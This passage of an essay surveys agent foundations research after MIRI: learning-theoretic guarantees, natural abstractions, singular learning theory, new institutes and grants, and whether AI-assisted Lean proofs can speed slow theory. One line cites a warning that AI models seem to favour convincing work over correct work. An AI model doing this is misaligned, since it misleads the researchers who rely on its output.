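Such an agent doesn't have to prove that an action is safe before taking it, so it avoids the problem that stopped MIRI's proof-based agents. But it learns by making mistakes, and the usual guarantees assume that it can recover from them. Kosoy's agenda has to deal with this limitation, which is serious if one mistake could be a catastrophe. The theory is also still far from practice. According to Resolution, guarantees that training converges on good behaviour exist for some algorithms that learn from reward, but not for neural networks or any other learner that could plausibly reach AGI.

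**Natural abstractions** is the idea that different minds will arrive at similar concepts. LessWrong's index of posts on *Agent Foundations* lists *Embedded Agency* next to an explanation of the field by John Wentworth, the best-known advocate of natural abstractions. The two programmes also share the practical goal of finding the things people care about inside an AI's model of the world.

Wentworth and David Lorell have made the idea precise. A variable $\Lambda$ is a natural summary of two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, if the parts are independent once $\Lambda$ is known and either part is enough to work out $\Lambda$. Suppose someone tosses a bent coin 2,000 times. Anyone who knows how biased the coin is learns nothing about the second thousand tosses from the first thousand, and either thousand is enough to estimate the bias closely.

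If another mind uses a different variable, $\Lambda'$, that also makes the two parts independent, then $\Lambda'$ determines $\Lambda$. Since $\Lambda$ can be worked out from $X_1$ alone and from $X_2$ alone, it must be independent of itself once $\Lambda'$ is known, and only a constant is independent of itself. The other mind's concept therefore contains the first mind's, though perhaps in an unfamiliar form. Real cases satisfy the conditions only approximately, and a concept like human wellbeing may not satisfy them at all. But researchers can look for shared concepts in separately trained neural networks, and failing to find them would count against the idea.

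**Singular learning theory** has the least in common with MIRI's agenda. It comes from the statistician Sumio Watanabe. AXRP's *31* (2024), a podcast interview with the mathematician Daniel Murfet, describes it as a theory of Bayesian statistics broad enough to cover deep neural networks. Many settings of a network's parameters can produce the same behaviour, and the theory measures how many. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of settings whose error is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. For small $\varepsilon$, this volume shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. A smaller $\lambda$ means more settings work almost equally well.

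Consider a model with two parameters, $x$ and $y$, each between $-1$ and 1. If its error is $x^2+y^2$, the settings with an error below 0.0001 form a disc with an area of about 0.0003. If its error is $x^2y^2$, they form a cross along both axes with an area of about 0.22, roughly 700 times larger. The learning coefficient is 1 in the first case and ½ in the second.

Watanabe showed that a Bayesian learner with $n$ examples favours the kind of solution that minimises, approximately,

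$$nL + \lambda \log n,$$

where $L$ is the average error per example. With little data the learner prefers a simple solution with a small $\lambda$. Suppose a more accurate solution has an $L$ that is lower by 0.01 but a $\lambda$ that is higher by 5. The learner switches to it after about 4,200 examples, and the switch can be abrupt. Developers would like to predict such changes in real networks. But they train networks by gradient descent, not by Bayesian updating, so it is an open question how closely the theory describes them. Nor is it meant to say which goals an AI should have. Resolution, whose founders include Murfet, expects it to show when to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for.

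How much MIRI's failure should worry these programmes depends on what was wrong with its agenda.

| Possible fault in MIRI's agenda | Learning-theoretic agenda | Natural abstractions | Singular learning theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| It relied on formal proof by the agent | Mostly avoids it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| It studied ideal agents far from deep learning | Shares it | Shares some of it | Mostly avoids it |
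| "Agent" is the wrong basic concept | Shares it | Shares little of it | Avoids it |
| Experiments could not correct it | Shares some of it | Mostly avoids it | Mostly avoids it |

Researchers outside MIRI's circle take the third fault seriously. In *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks, among other open questions, whether agency is a good way to think about AI in the abstract. If it isn't, better mathematics about agents won't help much.

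The last fault is the subject of a long-running forum dispute. One critic of agent foundations argued that a mathematical framework can be consistent and have nothing to do with reality, and that researchers now have cheap, somewhat agent-like AI models on which to test their ideas. The critic thought a theory that explained nothing about those models or about people was unlikely to describe the first dangerous AI. Someone replied that information theory and Turing's model of computation had come largely from thinking about first principles. The critic has the better argument about how to check a theory, but the reply is a fair reason not to demand experiments before the theory has been developed.

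Funders can reduce the risk that one flaw undermines all their projects by supporting work that would fail for different reasons. OpenAI gave this as a reason for its grant of about £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research. It argued that "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" will be especially important if current methods turn out not to scale. UK AISI, which set up the fund in 2025, has announced its first 60 awards and £27 million in total support. The topics include computational complexity, economics and game theory, so a mistake in one is less likely to affect the rest.

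### If MIRI did good work badly

If the execution explanation is right, a group with more outside criticism or a better command of existing mathematics should get further on similar questions. The explanation gives no reason to doubt the subject itself.

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, or RESI, may provide a test. Shafi Goldwasser, who won a Turing Award, founded it with Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a fellow cryptographer, and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team. They want to repeat what happened in cryptography. Early cipher designers patched each weakness as someone found it. Their successors defined "secure" precisely, then invented methods that met the definition under stated assumptions. Goldwasser helped invent one of these, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

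Like MIRI, RESI puts precise definitions ahead of testing, but its founders have already made that approach work in cryptography. On its website, RESI answers the question of whether the approach is fast enough with "It has to be". This explains why speed matters but gives no reason to expect it. RESI argues more convincingly that definitions and proofs of impossibility can inform current systems along the way. But cryptographers had the advantage of being able to say fairly clearly what an eavesdropper must not learn, and nobody can yet say as clearly what a superintelligence must not do.

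Unlike MIRI, Resolution also plans to publish openly by default, after checking for possible misuse, and to test theory against experiments. MIRI's critics would welcome both changes. Resolution's Agent Foundations team consists largely of people who worked at MIRI. If they make much faster progress at Resolution, that will be some evidence that MIRI's management or secrecy held them back, although Resolution's greater computing power and better AI tools could also explain the difference.

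### What the Resolution grant shows

Coefficient Giving has awarded Resolution $160 million, its largest AI safety grant ever and more than twenty times what MIRI spent in its most expensive year. Because the same grantmaker called MIRI's mathematics unimpressive in 2016, the grant could be read as a sign that it has changed its mind about agent foundations.

The record doesn't support that reading. Resolution launched in June 2026, under the name Sequent, with founders from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that works on singular learning theory. Pirate Wires (2026) reported the grant in the second week of July. In its announcement, Resolution said that $108 million of the grant was certain and the other $52 million depended on hiring and computing needs. The whole process had taken six weeks. The announcement didn't mention an Agent Foundations team, and neither did Coefficient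 Giving, which described the grant as support for an organisation led by Irving that was "scaling rigorous alignment research".

Coefficient Giving had some reason to expect that part of the money would go to agent foundations. In its launch announcement, Resolution had listed agent foundations as a topic within game theory, one of its five broad areas of interest. It also suggested that some deep ideas from agent foundations could be useful for language models in the near term, before the field reached its long-run goals. Irving later named agent foundations as one of the six areas in his initial portfolio.

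So the grant is good evidence that Coefficient Giving trusts Irving and likes his mixture of theory and experiment, but weak evidence of what it thinks about MIRI's old agenda. A grantmaker could agree with the 2016 advisers and still fund a portfolio in which agent foundations is a small part. Resolution's decision to hire the team is stronger evidence about the research, because its leaders could have hired other people.

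Besides Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant, the group includes Kaarel Hänni and Gillen, who had worked on a different team at MIRI. The group is now extending the work on condensation and trust, and looking for better foundations for game theory.

Gillen has several reasons to continue this work despite his doubts about time. Most engineers can predict how a design will behave in untested conditions, and he thinks AI developers will need the same ability before they can safely build a superintelligence. He sees value in continuing to "chip away" at the knowledge this requires. He also finds the questions interesting in themselves, and thinks researchers without curiosity easily drift away from the deepest confusions.

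The argument from future need is stronger than it may sound. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to superintelligence in three years and a 20% chance to a delay of 30 years, perhaps because of a halt. A programme with a 5% yearly chance of maturing has a 14% chance in the short case and a 79% chance in the long one. Overall its chance is

$$0.8 \times 0.14 + 0.2 \times 0.79 \approx 27\%,$$

and more than half of that comes from the less likely case. A researcher can expect superintelligence soon and still reasonably work for the possibility that it comes late.

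Gillen's other reason for joining was that Resolution would let the team try to use AI to speed up its work. He wasn't sure how much this would help. He had also worried that a group trying to automate alignment research might make AI more capable, though his best guess was that Resolution would avoid this.

### Can AI make slow theory fast enough?

In the model used above, a programme with a 5% yearly chance of maturing has a 37% chance over nine years. If the deadline falls to three years, its yearly chance must rise to

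$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%$$

to keep the same odds. That means working about three times as fast.

Irving thinks AI may speed up theory more than experimental research, because a computer can check proofs, which gives AI systems a reliable signal of success. The results of 2026 support him on proofs. AI refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. After OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results in October, *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) said that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems".

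Resolution has already used AI in this way for singular learning theory. In 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved that a shape defined by polynomial equations can be replaced with a closely related smooth one, even if it has sharp corners or crossings. Watanabe used this theorem, called resolution of singularities, to rewrite complicated error functions in simple forms like $x^2y^2$, from which the learning coefficient is easy to read off. Resolution's researchers wanted the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

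Clark (2026) describes the process in *Import AI 478*. One researcher worked with AI agents to write a short plan that people could follow and a 112-page plan divided into small steps. Another agent then managed a team of agents that worked out the mathematics, wrote the Lean code and checked that the project was on course. The agents produced about 600,000 lines in roughly a week for an estimated $135,000, less than one MIRI research fellow earned in a year. Resolution has since used the code to extend parts of singular learning theory.

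However, the detailed plan closely followed the existing literature, and other large formalisations have had similar guides. FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) reports that mathematicians and AI agents did most of the formalisation in half a month, mainly by following a book of more than 500 pages. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* turned a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry into code. These projects show how quickly people with AI can now check and organise known mathematics. The unit distance result was a real discovery, but Erdős had stated the question clearly in 1946. Agent foundations often lacks a clear question. For example, nobody has a satisfactory definition of logical counterfactuals, so an AI can't yet be asked to prove the right theorem about them.

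That limits what faster proofs can do. The table shows how a programme with a 5% yearly chance of success would do over three years if AI reduced the time spent on proofs to zero and left the rest of the work unchanged.

| Share of the work that consists of proofs | Overall speed-up | Chance of maturing in three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 14% |
| A quarter | 1.3 | 19% |
| Half | 2 | 26% |
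| Two-thirds | 3 | 37% |
| Nine-tenths | 10 | 79% |

Proofs would have to make up two-thirds of the work just to offset the lost six years. Nobody has measured proofs' share of the work in agent foundations, but MIRI's best result, logical induction, suggests that it is lower. The hard part there seems to have been finding the criterion, since many of the other properties followed from it fairly directly. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics in general. Its launch announcement also says that AI models certainly lack the research judgement of the best human researchers.

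A proof can now exist before anyone understands it. In *Resolutions*, Bhatt and Kollár (2026) released about 4.5 million lines of Lean code on 6 December 2026, from someone who wished to remain anonymous. The code proves resolution of singularities in positive and mixed characteristic, which covers number systems that Hironaka's theorem did not. The code compiled, which took several days. Bhatt and Kollár added explanations of some of the results, but a language model had written these from the code, and they did not guarantee that the explanations were correct. A checked proof is enough to settle a famous conjecture, but it does little for deconfusion if nobody can follow it.

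Mistaken concepts are also harder to catch than mistaken proofs. Demski warned in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* that AI models seem to produce convincing work over correct work when the two conflict. Lean largely removes this danger for proofs, but it would still accept correct theorems about a definition of "trust" that leaves out what people need from an AI they rely on.

Still, faster proofs can help researchers choose concepts. Researchers often judge a definition by working out what follows from it, as MIRI's researchers did with their early methods for logical uncertainty. If a team can do this in a day instead of several months, it can discard bad definitions sooner. RESI plans to use AI to stress-test definitions as well as to write proofs. The table separates work on proofs from work on concepts, so it probably understates the benefit of faster proofs.

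AI might also learn to choose concepts well. Irving expects skills that depend on judgement to lag behind skills with checkable answers, but not by years. If he is right, researchers may get AI help with choosing concepts only shortly before superintelligence arrives. A commenter on *Anti-Slop Interventions?* argued that building an aligned superintelligence is technically harder than building just any superintelligence, so people will be able to build the dangerous kind first, with or without AI assistants.

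In the model, if AI makes theory three times as fast but also cuts the time available from nine years to three, the chance of success is still 37%. AI assistance improves the odds only if it speeds up theory by a larger factor than it shortens the time available.

A halt on developing more capable AI could separate the two effects, if researchers could keep using existing models. Over 30 years, tripling the speed of a programme with a 5% chance of success per year would raise its overall chance from 79% to 99%. For a programme with a 1% chance per year, the overall chance would rise from 26% to 60%.
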